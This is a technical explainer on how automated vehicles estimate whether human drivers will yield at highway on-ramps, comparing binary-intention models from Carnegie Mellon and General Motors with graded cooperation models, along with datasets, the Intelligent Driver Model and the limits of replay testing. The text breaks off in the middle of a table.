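# Courtesy and cooperation in highway merging: discrete and continuous models of whether drivers yield

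## The merge and the terms needed to describe it

In a highway merge, a driver on an entrance ramp joins traffic that is already moving. The two vehicles that matter most are the ramp car, whose lane is about to end, and the main-lane car, which is in the lane the ramp car has to enter. The main-lane car is usually somewhat behind the spot where the ramp car would fit. The gap is the space between the main-lane car and the next car ahead of it. If the gap is too short, someone has to change speed.

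An automated vehicle, a car whose driving decisions are made by a computer, may be on the ramp and need a gap, or in the main lane with another car coming down the ramp. In both cases it needs to estimate whether the other driver will yield, that is, let it go first by slowing or by not closing the gap. Some engineers model the other driver's willingness as a hidden choice between yielding and not yielding. Others use a graded quantity, such as a level of cooperation or how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests. The choice of model affects what the automated vehicle can infer from a small change in another car's speed, and what it does next.

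### The ramp and the right of way

The shape of the ramp determines how much time the ramp driver has to merge. On a parallel ramp, an acceleration lane runs beside the highway and the driver picks where to move over. On a taper ramp, the lane narrows into the highway. Schester (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Autonomous Driving Highway On-Ramp Merge*, studied only tapers because he considers a parallel ramp closer to an ordinary lane change with a shrinking time window. Under the American guideline he cites, the taper length in feet is the lane width in feet multiplied by the speed limit in miles per hour, so a 12-foot lane at 70 mph calls for a taper of 840 feet, or 256 m. Real ramps can be much shorter. His example from the Southfield Freeway in Detroit is about 100 m long, while the guideline gives 201 m for that road's 55 mph limit. At that speed, a driver covers 100 m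 in about four seconds.

Most simulations replace this stretch of road with a single merge point, the place where the two paths become one. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes merges with a known merge point, which are common in cities, from merges with an unknown one, such as highway entrances, and treats only the first kind. Assuming a known merge point is a significant simplification for a highway with an acceleration lane, because neither driver knows the point beforehand. An analyst can find it afterwards from the recorded paths.

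Traffic law mostly puts the burden of yielding on the ramp car. Under rule 259 of Britain's Highway Code, in the chapter *Motorways 253 to 273*, joining drivers should give priority to traffic already on the motorway and match its speed to fit into the left-hand lane. Michigan's statute, as quoted in Michigan Auto Law's *Merging In Traffic Laws* (2026), obliges the merging vehicle to adjust its speed and yield to any vehicle close enough to be "an immediate hazard". Illinois divides the duty more evenly. Where a road has lanes for merging traffic, the Illinois General Assembly's *Merging traffic* requires the driver of each converging vehicle to adjust speed and lateral position to avoid a collision, regardless of the general right-of-way rule.

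### One merge in numbers

Suppose a ramp car is 60 m from the merge point and travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), while a main-lane car is 84 m from it and travels at 24 m/s (86 km/h). Dividing distance by speed gives each car's time to merge point, which is 3.0 s for the ramp car and 3.5 s for the main-lane car. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, use the same ratio to pick out interactions from recorded traffic, counting two cars as interacting if their arrival times are within 3 s of each other. The two cars here are 0.5 s apart, so they count as interacting.

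If neither driver reacts, the ramp car reaches the merge point first, with its front 12 m ahead of the main-lane car's front. If the cars are 4 m long, the gap between them is 8 m. It shrinks at 4 m/s, so they collide two seconds later. Braking steadily at 0.4 m/s² from the start is just enough for the main-lane driver to avoid contact, and a passenger would hardly feel it.

The constant-speed estimate is convenient, but it can quickly become inaccurate when drivers change speed. If the ramp car accelerates at 1 m/s² and the main-lane car slows at the same rate, they arrive after 2.8 s and 3.8 s respectively, so the ramp car is clearly first. If instead the ramp driver brakes at that rate to give way and the main-lane driver accelerates at that rate to get past, both cars arrive after about 3.3 s, even though the drivers agree that the main-lane car should go first.

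### When no gap opens

At these speeds the main-lane driver can make room with almost no inconvenience. Merging is harder in slow, dense traffic. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates a main lane moving at around 5 m/s, with cars 4 m long and gaps that can be under 2 m. The ramp car can't fit into a gap that small, so it gets in only if a main-lane driver lets the gap grow.

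A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles doesn't account for the possibility that their drivers might yield. It extrapolates each car's path, finds no opening and waits. Since the next cars look the same, it keeps waiting. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes it for robots among pedestrians. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours, although a path usually exists.

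Trautman argues that better prediction does not cure this, because the robot can freeze even with exact predictions of each person's path. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no way through, so the robot has to go around them, even though they would have parted to let it pass. The planner also needs a model of how people respond to the robot. Trautman tested planners with and without such a model over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall. In crowds approaching one person per square meter, a planner without the model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best planner that had it.

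The dining hall is only indirect evidence about highways, because cars in a lane can't sidestep as pedestrians can. But the same failure occurs in simulated merging. Bouton and colleagues declared a time-out whenever the automated vehicle, which was on the ramp, had not got 50 m past the merge point within 50 s. Among the planners that searched ahead through simulated futures, the one that assumed main-lane drivers would never react took the longest and timed out most often. A car that learned by trial and error could also freeze. When the researchers trained it in dense traffic from the beginning, it learned to stand still in the merge lane, which avoided every collision but never completed the merge, so they had to start its training in lighter traffic.

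Standing still is not safe on a real ramp either. Schester recounts a 2018 accident in which a driver ran into the back of an Apple automated vehicle that was waiting to enter a highway. One accident doesn't show how common such crashes are, but the danger is easy to explain. Drivers behind do not expect a stopped car there, and a stopped car needs a longer gap to merge than a moving one because it has lost its speed.

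### The Intelligent Driver Model

To test a merging strategy, researchers need simulated drivers for it to meet. Many start from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how one car follows another, which comes from Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It gives a car's acceleration as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

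where

- $v$ is the car's speed and $v_0$ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road;
- $s$ is the actual gap to the car in front, bumper to bumper, and $s^*$ the gap the driver wants;
- $\Delta v$ is the car's speed minus the speed of the car in front, positive when it is catching up;
- $s_0$ is the gap kept in standing traffic, and $T$ the time headway, the extra following distance measured in seconds of travel;
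- $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ the deceleration the driver finds comfortable;
- $\delta$ is an exponent that sets how the acceleration fades as the car nears $v_0$.

Treiber and colleagues use $v_0$ = 120 km/h, $T$ = 1.6 s, $a$ = 0.73 m/s², $b$ = 1.67 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4. Their full formula has one more term in $s^*$, which they set to zero. On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car accelerates towards $v_0$. As the actual gap falls below the wanted gap, the last term grows with the square of their ratio and the car brakes. The final part of $s^*$ makes a driver approaching a slower car want more room, and so brake earlier.

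A dense stream has no room to spare. If $s_0$ is 2 m, a driver following at a steady 5 m/s keeps a gap of about 2 + 5 × 1.6 = 10 m. A merging driver in a 4 m car who wants the same 10 m in front and leaves 10 m for the car behind needs a gap of 24 m. Drivers who obey the formula will never open such a gap by themselves.

The IDM also has no notion of a ramp. A driver in it responds to the car ahead in the same lane and to nothing else, so modelers who want a driver to make room usually project the ramp car onto the main lane. They imagine it there at its actual distance from the merge point, and let the main-lane driver follow this imaginary leader. (In the work of Bouton and colleagues, a cooperation level between 0 and 1 helps decide when that happens.)

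Applying the car-following formula to a projected ramp car without adjustment can produce unrealistic braking. In the example above, the projected car is 20 m ahead of the main-lane car, bumper to bumper, and 4 m/s slower. The wanted gap $s^*$ is about 84 m, and the formula gives a deceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage and about thirty times what is needed to avoid contact. The formula was designed for following, where the gap shrinks gradually, but here a leader appears suddenly at about a quarter of the wanted gap. A simulation of yielding therefore needs a cap on braking or different parameter values, and its results may depend on that choice as well as on the theory of cooperation being tested.

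### What the automated vehicle cannot see

Cameras and radar can measure another car's position and speed, but not whether its driver is inclined to make room. A quantity that affects what happens but that sensors cannot measure is called a hidden variable. A hidden variable that represents what a driver means to do is usually called an intention.

The automated vehicle cannot observe the value directly, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value, and revises it by Bayes' rule as the other car moves. Suppose it starts by giving yield and not yield equal probability. The main-lane car then slows slightly, which is three times as likely if the driver intends to yield as if the driver does not. The probability of yield rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A second observation of the same strength, if it is independent of the first, raises it to 0.9. For a graded variable, the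 belief is a curve over a range of values, and the vehicle revises it by the same rule.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model for planning with such a belief. Bouton and colleagues define it by a set of states (here the positions and speeds of the cars, plus the hidden variables), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a set of observations and their probabilities, a reward for good outcomes, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief. An automated vehicle with such a policy can move before it is certain whether a driver will yield. For example, it can creep forward when its belief that the driver will yield is 0.6 and commit to the merge at 0.95. Finding the best policy exactly is often intractable, so researchers use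 approximations, and two POMDPs for the same merge may perform differently only because their approximations differ.

### Recordings of real traffic

Checking whether drivers behave as any of these models assume requires recorded traffic data. Three public recordings often used are NGSIM, highD and INTERACTION. The figures below for NGSIM and highD are from Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, and those for INTERACTION are from Zhan and colleagues.

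| Recording | Place | Size | What it offers for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (highway part) | Interstate 80 and US 101, California, 2005–2006 | 9,206 vehicles, 90 minutes | Ramp merging in dense, slow traffic |
| highD | Six highway sites around Cologne, 2017–2018 | 110,000 vehicles, 16.5 hours | Car following and lane changes only |
| INTERACTION (merging part) | One site in Germany, one in China | 10,933 vehicles, about 133 minutes | City merging and a highway entrance |

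highD is the largest and cleanest of them. A drone filmed about 420 m of road at 25 frames a second, with position errors of a few centimeters. But it has no ramp merging, so it can inform a model of how drivers follow and change lanes, and not much more. NGSIM does have ramps. Its makers tracked cars with cameras on tall buildings, and the raw tracks contain cars that overlap and accelerations that no car could achieve; Krajewski and colleagues advise against using them unprocessed. This is awkward for anyone studying courtesy, since yielding often consists of a slight change in speed, which is where tracking errors do the most damage.

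INTERACTION also covers roundabouts and intersections, and Zhan and colleagues chose its sites for their frequent conflicts. In its merging data, 10,359 of the 10,933 vehicles come from the Chinese highway entrance, where some lanes follow the "zipper" custom of cars from each side taking turns. A model that fits these drivers well may fit drivers on an American ramp less well.

All three recordings capture drivers' movements but not their intentions. An analyst has to infer whether a driver yielded, typically from who went first, and that doesn't distinguish a polite driver from one who was merely slow.

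Recordings are also limited as a test of an automated vehicle, because in a replay test the other cars repeat their recorded paths whatever the automated vehicle does. Schester compares these cars to ghosts. Zhan and colleagues consider replay most suitable when the automated vehicle does not affect how the other cars move, but in a contested merge it strongly affects them. If the automated vehicle moves over expecting another driver to brake, that driver's car will slow only if the driver happened to brake for someone else in the recording.

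### Four things that can be discrete or continuous

It is tempting to call a whole model discrete or continuous. Usually it is a mixture, because the words can apply to at least four parts of it:

- The hidden disposition: Bouton and colleagues give each simulated driver a cooperation level anywhere from 0 to 1, but the automated vehicle's belief allows only for 0 and 1.
- The driver's response: the same simulated driver either follows the projected ramp car or ignores it, a plain switch, and then brakes by whatever graded amount the IDM gives.
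- The automated vehicle's own action: theirs picks from seven changes to its acceleration, while Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, allow any jerk (rate of change of acceleration) between −0.6 and 0.6 m/s³.
- The timing of decisions: the IDM defines an acceleration at every instant, while the automated vehicle of Bouton and colleagues chooses afresh every half second, and some models of human drivers have them revise their plans only now and then.

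Kruse and colleagues' system differs from Bouton and colleagues' both in its belief, which covers the whole range of cooperation levels, and in its planning method. If one system merges better than the other, that alone is therefore weak evidence for or against a two-valued intention.

Comparisons can also go wrong if they overlook which car is automated. Both of these studies put the automated car on the ramp. Others put it in the main lane, where it observes a ramp car and decides whether to let it in. Hu and colleagues train a single policy for both positions, and they have to give it the road priority as an input, separately from a graded "driver type". They also penalize the ramp car more heavily for a collision, because the main-lane car has the right of way.

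An automated vehicle's problem differs depending on whether it is on the ramp or in the main lane. When it is on the ramp, a main-lane driver who yields is usually being courteous, and a wrong guess leaves the vehicle at the end of its lane. When it is in the main lane, a ramp driver who yields is doing what most traffic codes require. The starting belief in "yield" should therefore probably be higher for a ramp driver than for a main-lane driver, and the same observation should be interpreted differently. Slowing by 1 m/s is a concession from a main-lane driver, but a ramp driver who does it may be following the law or may have noticed that the ramp is running out.

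## Intention as a choice between yielding and not yielding

When a ramp car slows by 1 m/s, an automated vehicle in the main lane mostly needs to predict which car will go first so that it can choose its own speed. It does not need to determine whether the ramp driver is polite, obeying the law or running out of road. The simplest model gives the ramp driver one of two intentions, yield or not yield, and estimates which is more likely.

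Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors developed this approach between 2013 and 2018. In all their systems the automated vehicle is in the main lane and a human drives the ramp car. *On-Demand Trajectory Predictions For Interaction Aware Highway Driving* (Anderson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2019) describes the reverse case, where a car on the ramp has to estimate whether a main-lane driver will make room. According to the paper, systems of this kind use a separate controller for each intention, meaning one rule for how a yielding driver moves and another for how a non-yielding driver moves.

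### Judging intention from the latest acceleration

*Autonomous Vehicle Social Behavior for Highway Entrance Ramp Management* (Wei, Dolan and Litkouhi, 2013) proposed a system called iPCB, short for "intention-integrated Prediction- and Cost function-Based". A patent on the same system, *Autonomous Driving Merge Management System* (Litkouhi, Wei and Dolan, 2014), describes how it works.

The system first calculates how the ramp car would have to move under each intention. A driver who means to yield should aim for a spot some distance behind the automated vehicle, and a driver who does not should aim for a spot the same distance ahead of it. The expected acceleration is

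$$a_I = k\,(t_I - t_{\text{main}})$$

where $t_I$ is the time the ramp car needs, at its current speed, to reach the spot that goes with intention $I$; $t_{\text{main}}$ is the time the automated vehicle needs to reach the end of the merging area; and $k$ is a constant. If the ramp car would get to its spot too late, the formula has it speed up. Real drivers won't match the formula exactly, so the inventors put a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s² around each of the two expected accelerations. The system then measures the ramp car's actual acceleration, reads off how probable it is under each curve, and applies Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5 for each intention.

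Next, the system compares 378 speed plans for the automated vehicle. It simulates each plan against a ramp driver who yields and against one who doesn't, and adds up costs for slow progress, discomfort, danger and fuel. The cost of the plan is the average of the two results, weighted by probability:

$$C = P(\text{yield})\,C_{\text{yield}} + P(\text{not yield})\,C_{\text{not yield}}$$

The vehicle follows the plan with the lowest penalty, which lets it hedge even though the intention has only two values. When yielding and not yielding are about equally likely, a plan that works tolerably in either case can have a lower penalty than one that is excellent in one case and dangerous in the other.

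The inventors compared iPCB with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a set distance to the car in front, and with geoACC, an extension that also accounts for cars on the ramp. GeoACC yields if the ramp car would arrive first and otherwise ignores it. In one of their examples, the ramp car would arrive first, so an automated vehicle using geoACC slows to let it in. But the ramp driver also slows to yield. The automated vehicle then slows further to keep its distance and ends up braking hard on a highway. With iPCB, the vehicle treats the ramp car's slowing as a sign of yielding and speeds up slightly, so both cars need only small changes of speed.

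In 10,000 simulated merges, the iPCB vehicle had to brake harder than 3 m/s² to avoid an accident 9 times, compared with 62 times for geoACC and 52 for ordinary ACC. Wei and colleagues report an overall improvement of 41.7%. That figure is probably too favorable to iPCB, because they measured it with the same cost functions that iPCB minimizes and the other two methods do not. The simulated ramp drivers were also easy to classify because each was assigned an intention either to yield or not to yield, so none was undecided.

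Dolan and Litkouhi later criticized their own system. Dong, Dolan and Litkouhi, in *Interactive Ramp Merging Planning in Autonomous Driving*, a 2017 paper, object that it considers only the ramp car's current state. As a result, they write, the estimated intention is unstable, and the automated vehicle oscillates or reacts late. (The 2014 patent mentions oscillation too, but as a fault of geoACC.)

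Suppose the expected acceleration is −1 m/s² for a driver who yields and +1 m/s² for one who doesn't. If the ramp car's measured acceleration is −0.5 m/s², the probability of yielding is 0.83. If the next measurement is +0.1 m/s², the probability is 0.42, regardless of the earlier measurement, because each calculation starts again from 0.5. An error of 0.3 m/s in the measured change of speed over half a second is enough to cause this reversal, even if the driver never moved the pedal.

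### Adding the speed history

*Intention Estimation For Ramp Merging Control In Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Dolan and Litkouhi, 2017) replaces the single acceleration with a short history of speeds. It uses a probabilistic graphical model, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, to split one complicated probability into several simple ones that engineers can learn from recorded traffic.

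The model estimates the ramp driver's intention, which the vehicle cannot observe, from the ramp car's recent speeds and each car's time to the merge point. It assumes that each speed depends only on the previous speed and the intention, and that the intention stays the same throughout the window of speeds the vehicle is examining. Dong and colleagues justify the second assumption by noting that drivers do not change their minds as fast as a computer updates its estimate.

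With these assumptions, the log-probability of an intention $I$ is, up to a constant that is the same for both intentions,

$$\log P(I \mid V, T_r, T_m) = \underbrace{\alpha\sum_{i=2}^{n} \log P(V_i \mid V_{i-1}, I)}_{\text{speed term}} + \underbrace{\log P(T_r, T_m \mid I)}_{\text{time term}} + \underbrace{\log P(I)}_{\text{prior term}}$$

where $V_1,\dots,V_n$ are the ramp car's recent speeds, $T_r$ and $T_m$ are the times to merge point of the ramp car and the main-lane car, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

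The speed term measures how typical each change of speed is for drivers with that intention. A change from 10 m/s to 9.8 m/s counts towards yield if it was common among drivers who yielded and rare among those who didn't. The time term does the same for arrival times, since a ramp car due at the merge point well before the main-lane car is less likely to yield. The prior term covers how common each intention is before the vehicle has observed anything. Logarithms turn a long product of small probabilities into a sum, which a computer can calculate without rounding the result to zero.

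To learn these probabilities, the engineers need recordings of ramp drivers already sorted into those who yielded and those who did not. *FG-GMM-based Interactive Behavior Estimation for Autonomous Driving Vehicles in Ramp Merging Control* (Lyu, Dong and Dolan, 2020), a successor that uses a different kind of graph, sorts them by which car reached the merge point first. "Intention" in these models therefore means the eventual order of the cars, so a driver who tried to get ahead and failed counts as having yielded.

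Here is an example with invented numbers. The prior is 0.5 for each intention, and $\alpha$ is 1. The automated vehicle observes five changes in the ramp car's speed, each 1.5 times as likely if the driver does not intend to yield. The odds of "not yield" are then

$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6 \text{ to } 1$$

which is a probability of 7.6/8.6, or about 0.88. No single change says much (one alone would give 0.6), but together they are fairly convincing. Now suppose that the arrival times are ten times as likely if the driver does intend to yield, perhaps because the ramp car is far behind. The odds fall to 0.76 to 1, and the probability of "not yield" to 0.43. The speeds suggest a driver in a hurry, but the car is probably too late to get ahead.

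The model may be overconfident after a series of five small speed increases. Dong and colleagues limit their updates to ten a second, so five changes take half a second, and a driver who presses the accelerator once produces all five. The model counts them as separate pieces of evidence because it uses only the previous speed, not whether the car was already accelerating.

The system picks the intention with the larger log-probability and passes it to an ordinary distance-keeping controller. If the ramp driver is not expected to yield, the controller treats the ramp car as the car in front and keeps a safe distance behind it, even though it is still on the ramp. If the ramp driver is expected to yield, the automated vehicle ignores the ramp car and accelerates towards the speed limit. If the two probabilities are equal, the vehicle cautiously assumes that the ramp driver will not yield, according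 to Litkouhi, Dong and Dolan's (2018) patent on the method, *Systems and methods for autonomous driving merging management*.

This hand-over is fast and lets a carmaker reuse a component it already sells. But it loses the hedging in iPCB, because a probability of 0.51 leads to the same command as a probability of 0.99.

Fixing the intention over the window also makes a change of mind slower to detect. Suppose the window holds ten speed changes, and the driver changes their mind halfway through. Each of the first five speed changes is 1.5 times as likely under "yield" as under "not yield", and the reverse holds for the last five. The two halves cancel, so the estimated probability of yielding is 0.5, although the driver has been accelerating for the last half second. A shorter window would detect the change of mind sooner, but would also be more sensitive to measurement errors.

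### Several ramp cars and a car in front

A ramp often has more than one car on it, and the automated vehicle usually has another car ahead of it in its own lane. In their second 2017 paper, Dong and colleagues extended the model to this situation. They run the same two-car model separately for each ramp car to estimate whether it intends to yield to the automated vehicle. They then repeat this for the car directly ahead of the automated vehicle in the main lane, to estimate which ramp cars will yield to that car.

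The "pivot" in each list is the rearmost ramp car that will not yield. The cars ahead of the pivot should also go first, and those behind it should yield. If every ramp car yields, there is no pivot. The automated vehicle then compares the two pivots to decide which car to follow.

Suppose there are three ramp cars, A, B and C, with A at the front. Only A will go ahead of the leading car, so A is the leading car's pivot. Both A and B will go ahead of the automated vehicle, so B is its pivot. B will therefore merge between the leading car and the automated vehicle, and the automated vehicle should follow B. If A were the pivot for both vehicles, A would merge in front of the leading car, and the automated vehicle could keep following the leading car.

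Dong and colleagues' five cases reduce to one rule. The automated vehicle follows its own pivot if that car is going to merge directly between it and the leading car, and otherwise follows the leading car. The rule depends on the estimates being consistent with each other, but the system estimates each ramp car's intention separately, so it could conclude that B will yield but that C, behind B, will not. C then becomes the pivot, and the automated vehicle may leave room for a car that is blocked behind B.

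The researchers trained and tested their model on the NGSIM highway recordings. They extracted 806 groups, each containing a main-lane car, its leading car and the cars on the ramp. Of these, 354 came from US-101 and 452 from Interstate 80. Traffic was congested, with average speeds of 12.4 and 14.2 m/s. They used 70% of the data for training and replayed the other 30%, with the automated vehicle replacing the recorded main-lane car and starting from the same position. One of the methods they compared, multi-policy decision making (MPDM), simulates a few possible behaviors forward in time and picks the most likely.

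| Method | How it treats ramp cars | Collision rate | Computing time per ramp car |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoACC | Follows the nearest car ahead, in the lane or on the ramp | 20.0% | 0.05 ms |
| iPCB | Estimates the nearest ramp driver's intention from the current state | 18.9% | 0.20 ms |
| MPDM | Simulates possible behaviors forward | 15.9% | 100.55 ms |
| Graphical model with pivots | Estimates every ramp driver's intention from the speed history | 7.2% | 0.08 ms |
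| Recorded human drivers | | 0.0% | |

If the researchers held out 30% of the groups, they tested on about 240. The new model would then have crashed about 17 times and MPDM about 38 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GeoACC and iPCB differ by only about three crashes, so these data give little reason to prefer either. These tests used recorded drivers, and iPCB did much worse in them than in its inventors' simulation, where the drivers had clear intentions and iPCB had far fewer emergencies than geoACC.

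Part of the new model's advantage may come from more cautious driving. Under this model, the automated vehicle was slower than the car in front in about 80% of cases when it reached the merge point, so the gap was growing. Under the other three methods, it was closing in on the car ahead about half the time. Human drivers usually had a growing gap too, but it was smaller than under the new model.

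Even so, a method that crashes in one merge out of fourteen is far from usable. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and list three likely causes, including the model's binary output.

### Smoothed positions and no fixed merge point

In *Smooth Behavioral Estimation For Ramp Merging Control In Autonomous Driving* (2018), Dong, Dolan and Litkouhi addressed two practical problems with the earlier model.

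Its speed measurements were unreliable because a ramp car is off to one side. Radar measures how fast the distance to another car is changing, which equals the difference in speed only if that car is directly ahead or behind. The model also needed a fixed merge point, which a ramp with an acceleration lane doesn't have. When a driver continued past the assumed merge point, the distance to it became negative and the arrival time was meaningless.

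The 2018 model instead uses a series of positions measured from the end of the acceleration lane. It estimates speeds from them with a Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, a standard method that goes through the measurements twice. On the forward pass, it predicts each position from the previous position and speed, assuming constant speed, and corrects the prediction using the new measurement. On the backward pass, it revises the earlier estimates using the later ones. This reduces the effect of a single bad measurement, because the estimate at that point also depends on the positions before and after it.

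The rest is similar to the 2017 model. The system feeds the smoothed speeds into learned probabilities for each intention and chooses the more likely intention. It no longer includes arrival times separately, because they follow from the positions and speeds. When it receives a new position, it drops the oldest one from the window and recomputes the estimate from scratch.

This time the researchers trained on a third of the 354 US-101 pairs, each made up of a main-lane car and a ramp car. They tested on the rest and on all 452 pairs from Interstate 80. In further tests, they replaced the recorded ramp car with a programmed one that kept its distance from the automated vehicle if that vehicle was ahead, and otherwise accelerated to the speed limit. The automated vehicle had no access to this program. The table shows the percentage of merges that ended in a collision. "Slot checking" is an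 older method that looks for a gap the merging car can reach.

| Method | US-101, replayed | I-80, replayed | Programmed ramp car, recorded starts | Programmed ramp car, 6,875 varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC extended to the ramp | 17.6 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Slot checking | 14.8 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| iPCB | 19.3 | 15.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2017 model with bell curves | 20.1 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
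| 2017 model | 8.7 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2018 smoothed model | 3.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Smoothing cut collisions on US-101 from about 21 out of 236 with the 2017 model to 8 or 9. On Interstate 80, they fell from about 34 to 24 out of 452. That second improvement is small enough that chance could account for some of it, but it is encouraging that a model trained in Los Angeles worked at all on a highway near San Francisco.

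The 2017 model with bell curves has the same graph and speed history as the full 2017 model, but it assumes that speed changes follow a bell curve, as iPCB did, instead of learning their distribution from data. On US-101 it crashed slightly more often than iPCB, so using the history can't be the whole reason the full 2017 model beat iPCB. Much of the gain seems to come from learning how real drivers change speed.

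When Dong and colleagues lengthened the window, collisions fell until it contained about 20 states, or two seconds of NGSIM data, and then rose again because old speeds were obscuring what the driver was doing now. With windows up to about that length, the version with smoothing had fewer collisions than the version without it.

### Why replay tests say little about interaction

The collision rates on recorded traffic all come from replay tests, where the ramp car can't react to the automated vehicle. Such tests can count crashes that would not happen on a road. Suppose a recorded main-lane driver slowed down and the ramp driver merged in response. If the automated vehicle replaces the main-lane driver and doesn't slow down, the ramp car still merges and the two collide. A real ramp driver would probably have noticed and waited.

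This also makes the 0% for human drivers less impressive than it looks, because the recorded drivers could react to each other, while the ramp car in the automated vehicle's test is still responding to the driver the automated vehicle replaced.

Replay can also hide faults. A ramp car that slowed down in the recording will slow down again, however aggressively the automated vehicle behaves. If the automated vehicle speeds up and cuts the ramp car off, the test may record a smooth merge. If it opens a gap that the original driver left closed, the ramp car won't use it, so the test counts the courtesy only as lost time.

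The two-valued models assume that the ramp driver's intention stays fixed for a while and that the automated vehicle's behavior doesn't change it. Both assumptions hold automatically in a replay, because the recording fixes the order in which the cars arrive. The test therefore can't penalize a model for ignoring that the ramp driver may still be deciding and waiting to see what the other car does.

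With a programmed ramp car that could brake for the automated vehicle, iPCB's collision rate fell from 19.3% to 0.9%, and the smoothed model's from 3.6% to 0.3%. Replay may explain a large part of the original rates, but Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the absence of noise in the simulator, and the programmed driver also follows a very simple strategy. Their experiment can't separate these causes.

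*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of replay more directly, in city driving. It ran four driving systems through reconstructed street scenes, first with replayed traffic and then with cars that follow their recorded path until something blocks them and then brake according to the IDM. Replay inflated the overall collision rate but under-counted the collisions that the tested system itself caused. The distortion is probably no smaller in highway merging, because the two cars in a merge depend on each other at least as much as cars on city streets do.

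Simulated drivers that react create a different problem, because the result depends on how their reactions are modeled. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that learned models of other drivers avoid many of the collisions that replay produces when the automated vehicle leaves its recorded path. But some still collided much more often when the vehicle left that path than when it followed it. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), replacing IDM cars with learned ones changed the scores of the planners under test. At one junction, the IDM car always forced its way through, while the learned car yielded.

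The Carnegie Mellon figures are still evidence about prediction. All the methods were tested on the same replayed cars, and the 2017 and 2018 models clearly did better than the others at anticipating what those cars would do. The figures are much weaker evidence of how often the vehicle would crash among drivers who respond to it, or whether those drivers would find it courteous.

### Yield or pass in newer systems

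The two-valued formulation is still in use. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) includes a merging example in which the automated vehicle is on the ramp and the main-lane car may yield or keep its speed. Each car can choose any speed in a range, but the method divides the range at its midpoint into a slow half and a fast half. It does this because the cars have to take opposite roles, one going first and the other falling in behind, and agreeing on those roles matters more than the exact speeds, which can be chosen later.

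*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary variable for a related maneuver, a highway lane change with no ramp. The automated vehicle is stuck behind a slower car and is trying to move left, and a car approaching from behind in the left lane will either yield or pass.

They use a Bayesian network, another kind of probabilistic graphical model, to estimate whether the other driver will yield. Its four inputs are the relative distance, speed and acceleration of the two cars, and the other driver's social value orientation, an angle meant to express how much weight the driver gives to others' interests. The 2017 Carnegie Mellon model forces a decision, whereas this network passes the probability of yielding to a deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation.

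In 5,000 simulated test runs, the combined system collided in 7.52% and completed the lane change in 92.02%. A plain DQN without the intention estimate collided in 16.74%, and the best of the other learning methods collided in 14.84%. Average speed was nearly the same, so slower driving does not explain the lower collision rate.

This is a substantial improvement, but it's unclear how much of it has to do with intentions. Wang and colleagues compute the social angle from the distances that the two cars cover in each time step:

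$$\varphi = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{distance covered by the automated vehicle}}{\text{distance covered by the other car}}\right)$$

If both cars travel at the same speed, the angle is 45°. If the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the other car at 42 m/s, it is about 36°. A driver who slows down for any reason therefore counts as more "prosocial". The angle is another way of expressing relative speed, which is already an input, but the network treats the two as independent evidence.

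The training data also have limits. Wang and colleagues found only 36 suitable conflicts in the US-101 recording, 16 where the other driver yielded and 20 where the driver passed. They divided these into about 2,200 frames, but frames from the same encounter are nearly identical. They also used the social angle to help label cases as yielding, so their finding that yielding drivers have larger angles is partly circular.

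The other cars in their simulation can react to the automated vehicle, which avoids the main weakness of replay. However, they follow the IDM for speed and a standard rule, MOBIL, for changing lanes, and neither includes a decision to let in a car waiting in the next lane. The network may have given the DQN a useful summary of relative motion, but it could not have detected an intention to yield because the simulated drivers had none.

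## What a two-valued intention leaves out

A model with only two intentions cannot represent a driver who makes a little room. It can estimate the probability that the driver will yield, but not how far the driver will drop back. This is the main objection to the binary variable. Critics can also object that the Carnegie Mellon models learn the intention from who arrived first, hold it fixed while estimating it, and act only on the more likely one. Those faults could affect a model with any number of intentions, and engineers can correct most of them without adding more intentions.

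### Probability and degree

Suppose an automated vehicle on the ramp needs a main-lane driver to open extra room within 3 s. Driver A will either brake at 2 m/s² or not brake at all, with equal odds. Driver B will certainly brake at 1 m/s². A car that brakes steadily at $a$ for a time $t$ drops back by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ compared with a car that keeps its speed. Driver A therefore opens either 9 m or nothing, an average of 4.5 m, and driver B always opens 4.5 m.

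| Extra room the merge needs | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | Enough half the time | Always enough |
| 6 m | Enough half the time | Never enough |

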